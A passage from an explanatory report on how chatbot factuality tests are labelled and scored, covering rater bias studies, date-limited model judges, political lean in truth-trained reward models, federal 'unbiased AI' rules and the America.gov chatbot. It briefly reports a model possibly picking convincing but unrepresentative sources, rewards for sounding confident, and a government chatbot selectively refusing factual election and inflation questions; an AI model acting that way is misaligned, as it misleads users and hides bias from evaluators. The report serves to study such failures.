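Automatic renewal would cut the cost, but it risks turning mistakes on the web into gold labels. When the Post asked ChatGPT for a voter guide for an address in Burke County, Georgia, it repeated the wrong congressional district from a small website that marks much of its content as AI-generated. A program that renewed labels by searching the web could have stored the same wrong district and penalized every chatbot that gave the right one. Limiting the search to a list of approved sources, like the one Niwa and colleagues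 used, would have excluded that site.

Models also misread good sources. When Sonnet 5 received a long extract from the right page, it matched the human label on about 75% of the claims in JSFactCheckBench. Newer models may do better, but an error rate near one in four would be far too high for gold labels, since each mistake affects the score of every model tested.

Software could instead monitor the pages behind the existing labels and alert a person when one changes. JSFactCheckBench would suit this well, because the raters recorded the address and passage for each claim they found evidence on, and they used only 667 different pages. But the software would miss a new law announced on a different page. It would also have no pages to monitor for the 29% of claims that lacked enough evidence, so people would still need to search again for those from time to time.

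Saving copies of the web pages makes old results easier to reproduce. A later team can give a new model the same evidence earlier models had, even if the websites have changed. But most pages are under copyright, and Niwa and colleagues released only the addresses and the quoted passages. Other researchers can repeat the experiments that used short passages, but the experiments that used whole pages will become harder to repeat as the sites change.

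Voters need a chatbot to find the current rule on the live web, and a test on a saved copy can't measure that either. Running both versions of the test helps locate a fault. If a model scores 90% on the saved pages but 75% on the live web with freshly checked labels, it can read the evidence well enough, and its developer should look first at its search results.

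## How much do labels depend on what the raters already believe?

Even a recently checked label depends on who checked it, because raters have beliefs about a topic before they look anything up. Some of those beliefs are wrong, out of date or influenced by politics.

Suppose a minister claims that hospital waiting times are falling, and three raters judge the claim without looking anything up:

| Rater | Verdict if waiting times are falling | Verdict if they are still rising |
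|---|---|---|
| Follows the monthly figures | True | False |
| Remembers last year's figures, when times were rising | False | False |
| Supports the government | True | True |

Only the rater who follows the monthly figures gives a verdict that depends on the facts. The rater with last year's figures rejects the claim even when it is true, and the government's supporter accepts it even when it is false. A single label doesn't show whether a rater is out of date or partisan. An opponent of the government who rejects the claim in both cases gives the same labels as the rater with last year's figures.

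### Do better-informed raters give better labels?

They usually do, if "better" means closer to what professionals say. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,128 Americans each rate the accuracy of 20 news articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking. Half the raters saw only the headline and opening lines, and the other half also saw the publisher. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in full.

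Raters with above-average political knowledge agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did those who did well on a test of reflective thinking. Both results held among Democrats and among Republicans, so party alone doesn't explain the effect of knowledge. Democrats also agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on articles that weren't about politics.

Choosing knowledgeable raters matters less when a tester averages many ratings. A politically balanced crowd of 26 did about as well as 26 people from the more knowledgeable half, because individual mistakes partly cancelled out. But selecting for knowledge roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement among the fact-checkers. Averaging helps little in a test with three raters per claim, like the Japanese set with the ambulance question, so each rater's knowledge matters more.

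Allen and colleagues measured raters' political knowledge but didn't vary it experimentally. People who know more about politics may also read more carefully, which would produce the same result.

### What changes when raters look for evidence

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) tested whether research makes raters of different politics agree more. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and sorted them into liberals, moderates and conservatives. They analysed 368 articles. Under each of three conditions, 18 people from each political group scored every article from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading).

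In the no-research condition, raters only opened the article. In the own-search condition, they also had to search the web and paste in a link to the best evidence they found. In the shared-links condition, they instead reviewed up to four links submitted by raters in the own-search condition, including the most popular link among liberals, among moderates and among conservatives.

Four journalists also researched and rated the articles. To score a panel, Resnick and colleagues averaged its ratings and measured how well the averages correlated with the ratings of one journalist outside the panel. Each journalist took a turn as the outsider. The researchers scored panels of journalists the same way. A single journalist scored 0.65, two scored 0.70 and three scored 0.73.

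| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| The same, for 109 political articles | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

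Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement, and by more than the first row suggests. Even two groups with identical politics wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because an average of 18 ratings still contains some noise. If the agreement between individual raters is ρ, two random groups of k raters should correlate at about

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Measured agreement was 0.42 with no research, 0.46 with raters' own searches and 0.51 with shared links. For groups of 18, the formula gives ceilings of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. The shortfall between liberals and conservatives therefore fell by roughly half, from about 0.11 with no research to 0.06 with their own searches and 0.05 with shared links.

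Most of that improvement came from the articles that Allen and colleagues had used. On the rest, the correlation rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 at most. Correlation also doesn't measure any constant difference between the groups. If conservatives had scored every article one point lower than liberals did, the correlation would have been perfect.

Sixteen raters who did their own searches were enough to narrowly outperform three journalists. When Resnick and colleagues repeatedly resampled the articles, 18 such raters outperformed the three journalists in 66% of the samples, and 54 raters did so in 97%. On political articles, even 54 raters did worse than three journalists, though that estimate is rough because there were so few of these articles.

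Raters agreed more with each other when they saw the same links, but large panels then agreed less with the journalists than when raters searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that people who look at the same pages make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. A tester who shows every rater the same search results should expect high agreement, partly because the raters may share mistakes.

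The searchers may also have been better raters to begin with. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the entry stage, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research. All the ratings also came weeks or months after publication, when some fact-checks were probably online. A searcher and a journalist who find the same fact-check will agree without either weighing much evidence, much as some models matched PolitiFact by finding its verdicts.

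In *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023), Resnick advises using crowds in place of journalists only if the crowds search before judging. That seems right for a panel of 16 or more, but with one searcher per article, the correlation with a journalist was only 0.52.

The experiment gives less evidence about why the groups disagreed. Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as the truth, plus an offset shared by the rater's group, plus individual noise. The offset can come from ideology or limited expertise, and their data can't separate the two. Searching may have supplied missing facts, weakened party loyalty, or both.

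### Why two earlier studies seemed to disagree

Resnick and colleagues took their articles from two studies that had reached opposite conclusions. Allen and colleagues found that 22 people who saw only a headline, the opening lines and the publisher's name could do better than a professional. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had people judge news within three days of publication. A crowd of 25 matched the journalists' majority verdict less often (62% of articles) than a single journalist did (69%).

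The scoring explains much of the difference. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is less noisy, so it is easier to match. The fact-checkers correlated with each other at 0.62, so a crowd's correlation with one of them should be about √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.86 times its correlation with the average of three. This lowers the crowd's 0.66 to about 0.57, below the fact-checkers' 0.62. Allen and colleagues' appendix confirms that the crowd did slightly worse than the fact-checkers when both were scored the same way. The articles probably don't explain the difference, since Resnick and colleagues found similar results on both sets.

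Chance may explain some of the rest. Godel and colleagues scored 135 articles, so each percentage had a margin of error of about 8 points, and the crowd trailed the journalist by only 7. Their scoring also wasn't quite equal, because they had to compare each journalist with a smaller panel than the one they used for the crowd.

Together, the two studies suggest that a crowd doing little or no research is slightly worse than one professional. These studies and the one by Resnick and colleagues don't settle whether crowds are especially bad at judging fresh news, because only Godel and colleagues collected ratings while the news was fresh. Anyone who hires crowd workers to grade chatbots' answers about this week's events should treat the result with sixteen raters cautiously.

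### Liking the speaker

Partisan raters might accept claims from their own side too readily. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022) tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Soprano (2023), one of the team, gives a full account in *In Crowd Veritas*.

The study reused 180 political statements from *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021). PolitiFact had rated 120 of them, and an Australian fact-checking team had rated the other 60. An exploratory analysis of the workers' earlier ratings had suggested that Republicans and very conservative workers overestimated truthfulness most, especially for statements from their own side.

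The new experiment, with 302 American workers, didn't confirm that pattern. Draws and colleagues found no significant interaction between the worker's party and the speaker's (p = 0.11). The workers did rate statements as truer when they liked the speaker, but the correlation was weak, at 0.25, and may partly reflect people coming to like a politician whose statement they believe.

Workers of all kinds tended to rate statements as truer than they were, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true). The set had equal numbers of true, middling and false statements, so a worker who always chose the middle would have had an average error of zero. Careless clicking in the middle therefore can't explain the result, though a general habit of agreeing could.

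More confident workers made larger errors. So did workers with a stronger belief in science, the opposite of what Draws and colleagues had predicted. Neither trust in politics nor reasoning ability had a clear effect. The result for reasoning ability differs from what Allen and colleagues found, perhaps because many crowd workers have seen the standard reasoning questions before.

A party effect could exist even though none was found, since only 11% of the people who began the task finished it, and over half of those who did were Democrats. But a tester who balances a panel only by party may miss the weak effect that did appear. Hiding the speaker's name would be an easy fix for many claims, although some, such as "I voted against the war", can't be understood without it.

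These workers had to cite a web page to support each verdict. Asking for evidence is one of eleven countermeasures against bias that Soprano lists, but here it didn't prevent the overestimates. Beliefs can also affect which claims people check. *Trust the crowd* reports that crowd fact-checkers, such as Community Notes writers, more often check claims from people they disagree with.

### When searching makes things worse

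Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which they encouraged or required people to search online before judging a news article. Six professional fact-checkers supplied the labels. In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles:

| Experiment | Change in share rating false news "true" | Change in share rating true news "true" |
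|---|---|---|
| 1: searchers compared with others, within 48 hours | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2: same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3: same people before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4: same people before and after, COVID-19 news | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5: searchers compared with others, search required | +10.7 | +15 |

The clearest pattern is that searching made people more likely to believe news in general, whether true or false. In experiments 1 and 5, belief in true news rose more than belief in false news, so searchers became slightly better at telling them apart. In the before-and-after experiments, belief in false news rose more. Chance could explain the rises for true news in experiments 2 and 4.

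Experiment 2 also shows that searching can undo a correct judgement. Of the people who had rightly called an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to "false or misleading".

In experiment 5, a browser plug-in recorded people's Google searches and the results. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates, and reliable outlets had no reason to use that phrase. Of the searches that included both words, 63% returned an unreliable site, while no search for "famine" without "engineered" did.

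People whose search results came only from very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe false news than people who hadn't searched, so reliable results seem to have prevented harm without correcting false beliefs. But Aslett and colleagues didn't assign the results at random, and people who search well probably differ in other ways. Agreement among the fact-checkers was also only moderate (kappa = 0.42). When Aslett and colleagues kept only articles whose verdict didn't depend on a single fact-checker, the effect was no longer significant in two of four experiments.

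These results are compatible with those of Resnick and colleagues. A correlation measures whether a panel ranks articles in the right order, so it wouldn't fall if searching made everyone slightly more likely to believe every article. Resnick and colleagues also excluded people who failed a short knowledge quiz, and averaged many ratings. Delay alone doesn't explain the difference, because Aslett and colleagues still found the effect months after publication.

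Search seems to help when reliable sites have covered the subject, when the rater words the query neutrally and when a tester averages several independent searches. It helped in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, where the average credibility that 104 people gave the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched for information about them. COVID-19 was very well covered by then. Search is most likely to harm when a claim is obscure and the rater pastes its wording into the search box.

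Raters who check chatbots can easily make that mistake, because they start with a sentence to verify. If the chatbot took a falsehood from an unreliable website, a rater who pastes the sentence into Google may well find that same website. Niwa and colleagues' approved list of domains reduces this risk. A tester could also require raters to rephrase the claim as a neutral question before searching.

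### What AI developers told their raters

Developers have tried several ways to stop labels from depending on what raters know. When Google built LaMDA, an early chatbot model, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) asked crowd workers whether they already knew each factual claim to be true. If three workers all did, the team treated the claim as common knowledge and didn't check it against outside sources.

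This saves effort on claims such as "Paris is in France", but it lets widely held mistakes through. If 60% of workers believe a misconception, three random workers will all believe it 22% of the time (0.6³). If 90% believe it, that rises to 73%. Recently changed facts are especially risky because nearly everyone may remember the same outdated answer.

OpenAI relied less on raters' memory for WebGPT, a model that searched the web and quoted its sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) spared raters from doing their own research by having them judge whether the quotations supported the answer's claims and how trustworthy the sources were. But the model chose the evidence, and the team warned that a capable model could pick sources that people find convincing even when they don't reflect the evidence fairly. Raters' beliefs can also affect their trust ratings, since a conservative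 and a liberal may disagree about whether Fox News or the *New York Times* is trustworthy.

Attribution studies go further and don't have raters judge truth at all. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, told raters to judge only whether a statement followed from a given source, meaning that one could fairly write "According to this source" in front of it. A rater who knows that the source is wrong should still pass a statement that follows from it.

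This rule should make outdated knowledge and party loyalty matter much less, but it also stops well-informed raters from using what they know. Testers who want to measure factual correctness could ask raters separately whether the source supports the claim and whether they have any reason to think the source is wrong or out of date. They could then send the claims with doubtful sources to someone who can check them.

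Wording can mislead raters too, particularly those who don't know the subject. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to write more or less assertively and compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks. The workers missed more factual errors when the answers sounded confident. A developer who trains a model on such ratings may therefore reward it for sounding confident. Splitting an answer into plain claims before rating it removes much of the tone, which is another reason to do it.

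### Judges whose knowledge stops at a date

Model judges have the same problems as human raters, but their information ends more abruptly. Training data that stop in October 2023 describe Sheikh Hasina as the prime minister of Bangladesh, so a judge trained on them may reject the true claim that she resigned in August 2024, just as the rater with last year's figures rejected the claim about waiting times.

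Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, developed a probe that asks a model what its verdicts rest on. They used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small OpenAI model with an October 2023 cutoff. They first asked it about 20 events and kept the eight on which it reported no reliable knowledge. Another model then wrote 800 false claims about those events. For each claim, GPT-4o-mini gave a verdict and chose one of four bases for it:

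| Basis | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | It remembers specific facts | 1 |
| General knowledge | It knows enough about the topic to refute the claim | 370 |
| Pattern recognition | The claim resembles a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| No basis | It has nothing reliable to go on | 398 |

In the main experiment, the model rated the believability of 240 of these false claims and 40 true ones about the same events on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, it rated true claims 1.27 points above false ones where it had reported general knowledge, but only 0.28 points above where it had reported no basis. The model's reports about its own knowledge therefore helped predict how well it would judge the claims.

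Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose January 2025 cutoff came after the events. They tested each model on the false claims for which it had reported no basis:

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the 40 true claims | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| Average rating of false claims with no basis | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| Gap | 0.28 | 0.88 |

GPT-4o-mini rated true news almost exactly at the middle of the scale, which suggests uncertainty more than rejection. Gemini gave true news higher belief ratings, as one would expect from its later cutoff, but it also gave false claims higher ratings. The models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the later cutoff helped. Both models also answered as simulated American adults, so some of their ratings may be guesses about what such people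 would believe.

For studying outdated knowledge, a larger gap is that the probe can't show how often the model rejected true news because its knowledge was out of date, since Guo and colleagues applied the claim-by-claim questions only to false claims. Their "general knowledge" label also doesn't separate current knowledge from outdated knowledge. A model can use general knowledge to correctly reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips, but it could just as easily use it to wrongly conclude that a long-serving prime minister is still in office.

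Without facts, a judge has to rely on how a claim sounds. Guo and colleagues briefed the models on persuasion techniques common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear. The briefing included a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. On claims with no basis, it widened GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.28 to 1.66. Without the reminder, Gemini's gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims as more suspect. Among 749 human participants, the briefing had no significant effect on average, though it seemed to help with claims they found unfamiliar.

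A judge that relies on style will be easy to fool. One model wrote all the false claims in this study, which could have given them a recognisable tone, and a false claim written like a dull news report might pass. Retrieval is a better remedy when evidence exists. Testers could use the probe to decide when to require retrieval. They would accept a judge's unaided verdict only when the judge reports specific facts and the claim concerns something that can't have changed since the judge's training cutoff.

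### An experiment that would isolate prior knowledge

None of these studies varied only what raters knew about the facts behind a claim. To do that, researchers would recruit equal numbers of raters from each party and randomly give each person one of three short texts: current facts about a topic, last year's facts about it, or something unrelated. Everyone would then judge the same claims.

The claims would need to vary in whether they are true, which party they flatter, and whether the relevant facts changed during the past year. The correct answers should come from records that raters in both parties accept, because journalists' verdicts may contain the same biases the experiment is meant to measure.

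If knowledge helps, people who read the current facts should accept more true claims and reject more false ones than those who read the unrelated text. If outdated knowledge lowers accuracy, people who read last year's facts should do worse only on claims about what has changed. If partisanship matters, raters should be more likely to accept claims that flatter their own party, whether the claims are true or false. If that partisan gap is smaller among people who read the current facts, some of the apparent partisanship came from not knowing the facts, which Resnick and colleagues couldn't determine. Letting a random half of each group search before judging would show whether searching corrects old information or mainly helps people confirm what they already think.

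The experiment could be better controlled with model judges. A developer could continue training two copies of the same model on equal amounts of news, one with articles up to January and the other with articles up to July. Both copies would judge the same true and false claims about events from February to June, first from memory and then with the same web pages provided. Any difference between their judgments that remained with the pages would show how far a judge's old knowledge overrides the evidence it reads.

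## Does scoring for truth favour one political side?

A factuality score could lean left or right even if every rater were careful and well informed. If the evidence supports more of one party's claims than the other's, a model that learns to favour true statements may also favour that party's statements. A fault in the test could produce the same lean, and it is hard to tell which is the cause.

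### Rewarding truth, then testing for politics

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* using reward models, which give text numerical scores that developers use to train another model. Most reward models learn from people's preferences between answers. They tested three public models of this kind, and all three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average. This result is little evidence about truth, because people may prefer an answer for many reasons other than its truth, including its politics.

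The team therefore trained its own reward models to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. It used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions
- FEVER, a set of claims about subjects covered in Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions
- about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote for the study

The team trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on each dataset (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). They ran each of the twelve combinations of dataset and model size five times, on different splits of the data.

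To measure political lean, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, a set they named TwinViews-13k. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that business should be regulated more to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one is that it should be regulated less to promote innovation and growth.

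In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

Political questions in the training data don't seem to explain this. Fulay and colleagues searched for them with keywords, checked the matches by hand, and found that about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of each other dataset was political. They removed these items before training. The 2% figure is a little puzzling because their breakdown by topic lists 201 political examples in TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions. Each question has several true and false answers, so the percentage may count answers instead of questions.

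The twelve combinations were not independent tests, so the eleven that favoured the left are weaker evidence than the count suggests. All twelve scored the same pairs of statements and started from the same family of models, and a flaw in the pairs would push every combination in the same direction. Independent coin tosses would produce a result at least that lopsided in the left's favour about 0.3% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply here.

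### The topics that ran the other way

The lean varied a lot by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated the overall gap in scores between right-leaning and left-leaning statements, then estimated how much each topic changed it. The table shows the sum of these two numbers for each topic. A positive figure means right-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Models trained on true and false statements | Models trained on human preferences |
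|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Education | +0.02 | −0.41 |
| Healthcare | +0.02 | −0.54 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |

The two columns use different scales, so only figures in the same column are comparable, and those near zero may be noise.

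The models trained on truth favoured the right most clearly on the death penalty and the left most clearly on labour unions. It's hard to see which facts from Wikipedia or a science quiz would support either position. Science most obviously supports the left's factual claims on climate change, yet the lean there was small and not significantly different from the overall gap.

### Four possible causes

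| Possible cause | What we would expect to see | Did Fulay and colleagues test it? |
|---|---|---|
| True facts support more left-leaning positions | A large lean where evidence bears on the dispute, and little on questions of pure value | Not directly |
| The models learned from their original training text that factual writing and left-leaning views go together | A lean even on questions of value, which changes if the original text changes | No |
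| True statements happen to share wording with left-leaning ones | The same lean in a simple model that sees only words and short phrases | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 wrote more convincing statements for the left | A smaller lean when supporters of each side write their own statements | Only by checking the pairs |

Fulay and colleagues tested whether wording could explain the lean by training a much simpler model that sees only runs of up to three words. For example, if false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often than their opposites do, a reward model could learn to give statements containing "not" lower scores and would then look biased against the right. The simpler model leaned the same way as the large models on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording is the most likely explanation for that dataset. On the other three datasets, it showed no clear relationship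 to the large models' lean. The test would miss subtler features of style, such as a moderate tone.

The idea that true facts favour the left doesn't fit the topic results well, for the reasons above, although removing the climate questions may have weakened the effect on that topic. An association learned from the original training text fits better, because it could produce a lean on labour unions without any relevant facts. The trend with model size doesn't help decide between these explanations, because larger models learn more associations and more facts.

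The pairs are a serious concern. Two members of the team read random samples of the statements and found none labelled with the wrong political side. But when they used Gemma, a small Google model, to classify all the statements, it gave the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal and the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. GPT-3.5 may have written some conservative positions in language more typical of the left, which the team noticed in a statement about parents' choice of early education. Gemma could also have a political lean.

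Some pairs aren't direct opposites either. On clean energy, the left-leaning statement is a prediction that investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is a complaint that subsidies "distort the market and waste taxpayer money", so both could be true. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two sides similar in style and length, but the prompt printed in their appendix doesn't include that instruction.

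The team could have run a simple control by training the same models again with the true and false labels shuffled at random. If those models also leaned left, the cause would be the pairs or the original models rather than training on truth.

If shuffling removed the lean, researchers could replace the opinions with checkable facts that each party likes to cite. A model that has learned to reward truth should score both parties' facts equally. If it scores the right's facts lower, it has learned to reward something other than truth.

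The models in this study are old and small by current standards, and none is a chatbot, so the result is a poor guide to how today's chatbots answer political questions. It does give developers a reason to check for a political lean after training a model for factuality, even when the training data contain almost no politics, but it doesn't show that the truth leans left.

### Is the model less accurate, or is the marking harsher?

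Most TwinViews statements are opinions, which have no correct verdict, so a gap between the two sides' scores doesn't measure a difference in accuracy. A test with true and false labels can measure accuracy for each side, but its results can also mislead.

Suppose a model judges 100 claims that the left likes to make and 100 that the right likes to make. The grader reports 10 errors on the left's claims and 20 on the right's. Here are two ways to get that result:

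| | Left's claims: real errors | Left's claims: correct answers marked wrong | Right's claims: real errors | Right's claims: correct answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is less accurate about the right's claims | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| The grader is harsher on answers about the right's claims | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A less accurate model and a harsher grader can produce the same reported errors, but they need different fixes. In the first case, the developer should fix the model; in the second, the developer should fix the grader before using its scores as a training reward. Human raters' agreement with fact-checkers differs by party, and a model grader may have picked up a political lean in training.

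To find out which it is, testers can give the grader planted answers. They write some correct and some incorrect answers about each side's claims, using facts that people in both parties accept, and count the grader's mistakes. Let r be the error rate the grader reports, f the share of correct answers it rejects and m the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model's real error rate is then

e = (r − f) / (1 − f − m)

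In the second row of the table, the grader rejects 10 of the 90 correct answers about the right's claims, so f is 0.11. It accepts no wrong answers, so m is 0. With r = 0.20, the formula gives a real error rate of 0.10, the same as for the left's claims. In the first row, f is 0 and the real error rate stays at 0.20. The planted answers have to be about as hard to grade as the model's own, or the measured f and m won't apply to the model's answers.

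A gap can also appear when neither the model nor the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a test includes 100 claims from each side, and 60 of the right's and 40 of the left's are false. A perfect model would reject 60 claims from the right and 40 from the left, so anyone who measures bias by counting rejections would report a 20-point bias against the right. If the test included more of the left's false claims than the right's, the apparent bias would reverse. Testers should therefore use equal numbers of true and false claims from each side, and report the model's mistakes on true and false claims separately.

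### What the US government asks for

The US government has tried to set a standard for the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets out truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains to federal agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending.

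The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis. It should put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The neutrality principle requires a model to be nonpartisan and not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (also quoted in *Federal ‘Unbiased AI’ Rules*). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

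Few people would object to the truth-seeking principle as written. It asks for roughly what evaluators who score calibration want. But someone still has to decide which information is reliable and which accurate statements count as dogma.

The order's example of a dogma comes from the left. It blames diversity, equity and inclusion for "the suppression or distortion of factual information" in AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that models built on such principles could cause "algorithmic discrimination". They have a point, because a developer who alters historical facts to serve a social goal makes the model less accurate. But a company that wants federal contracts now has more reason to look for a left-wing slant than a right-wing one.

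Vought's memo asks vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Vought presents this as a way to increase trust. Agencies must also give their employees a way to report models that break the rules, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, objects that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinises existing contracts only weakly. Self-evaluation seems the more serious problem, because political bias can be measured in so many ways. A vendor could compare scores on paired opinions, the length of replies to each side or errors on each side's claims, and then disclose only the result that looked best. Agencies could avoid this by writing one test themselves, keeping the questions private and running it on every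 model they consider.

### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov that answers questions from official sources, using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) reports that CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale found its answers contradicted many of Trump's claims. They gave Joe Biden's certified victory in 2020 as 306 electoral votes to 232, and stated that grocery prices had not fallen since January 2025 and that official data did not support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment.

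The next morning, Dale posted that the administration seemed to have altered the chatbot to stop it from debunking the president's lies. The chatbot now refused to answer questions about the 2020 election and inflation that it had answered the day before. Raw Story's headline presents the reprogramming as fact, but Dale wrote only that it appeared to have happened.

Dale also posted an update, which Leeman (2026) quotes in *Trump's AI Chatbot No Longer Refuting All His Wild Claims*. By late morning, the chatbot was answering again, in more detail than on the first day. Two other accounts fill in the timeline, one from AP, published by ABC News as *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), and one from Axios, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026).

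| When | Who asked | Response on the 2020 election |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | AP, CNN and Axios | Biden won, or no fraud that changed the outcome |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | AP | Refusal |
| 30 September, early morning | Dale | Refusal |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Lotz | Refusal, though a colleague in Arkansas got an answer that morning |
| 30 September, late morning | Dale and Leeman | Detailed answers |
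| 30 September, late afternoon | Lotz | Biden won |

Wording may have mattered too. When Leeman asked whether Trump had inherited the worst inflation in history, the chatbot declined to answer, saying that was "an opinion". On the same day, it rejected the claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever and cited the official price index, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

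It is unclear whether someone changed the chatbot to protect the president. The White House replied only that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with accurate information. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question close to the model's limit for "too political" may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Gemini and Grok may also treat it differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the chatbot's guardrails might also be aligning its answers with what the president or his party wants.

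It seems unlikely that chance alone explains the refusals, since several people got the same kind on several subjects that morning. Someone may have tightened an instruction and then loosened it. But that wouldn't show why they did it, since a clumsy attempt to keep a chatbot meant for passport and Medicare questions out of politics would look much the same. The claim that the chatbot stopped correcting the president is true only for some questions during some hours.

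Many factuality tests would not count refusals like these as errors. Suppose a tester gives a chatbot ten false claims by the president and ten by the president's opponents. It corrects all ten of the opponents' claims but only two of the president's, and declines to discuss the other eight. Its precision is 100% for both sides because every answer it gives is true. To detect the imbalance, testers need to report refusals separately for each side. Calling an election result "political commentary" is also hard to reconcile with a rule that models must be truthful when people ask for facts, though it may look neutral.

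The reporters mostly asked about Trump's claims, so their results can't show whether the refusals were one-sided. A better test would ask the chatbot about equal numbers of false claims from each party, using the same neutral wording and repeating each question many times over several days.

The testers would also need labels that don't come only from government websites. The chatbot's answer to AP described federal climate pages as attributing recent warming largely to human emissions. If the administration rewrote those pages, a chatbot that accurately reports official sources would give a different answer even if nobody changed the model.

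## When is a scientific claim settled enough to score?

A tester who doesn't want to rely on a government website to label climate claims can rely on scientists' views instead. This works well for the cause of recent warming, which researchers have studied for decades and largely agree on, but badly for a result that came out last month. Many of the health and science questions people ask chatbots fall in between.

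### From one finding to a consensus

A scientific claim usually starts as a single study. Other teams try to repeat it, reviewers pool the results, and official bodies turn the pooled result into guidance. A label can be wrong at any of these stages.

Single studies are the least reliable, especially small ones. Suppose scientists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive each time. About 45 of the 900 false ideas will then get a positive result. How many of the true ideas get one depends largely on the size of the studies:

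| | Large studies, which detect 80% of true effects | Small studies, which detect 20% |
|---|---|---|
| True ideas with a positive result | 80 | 20 |
| False ideas with a positive result | 45 | 45 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 64% | 31% |
| The same, after a second independent positive result | 97% | 64% |

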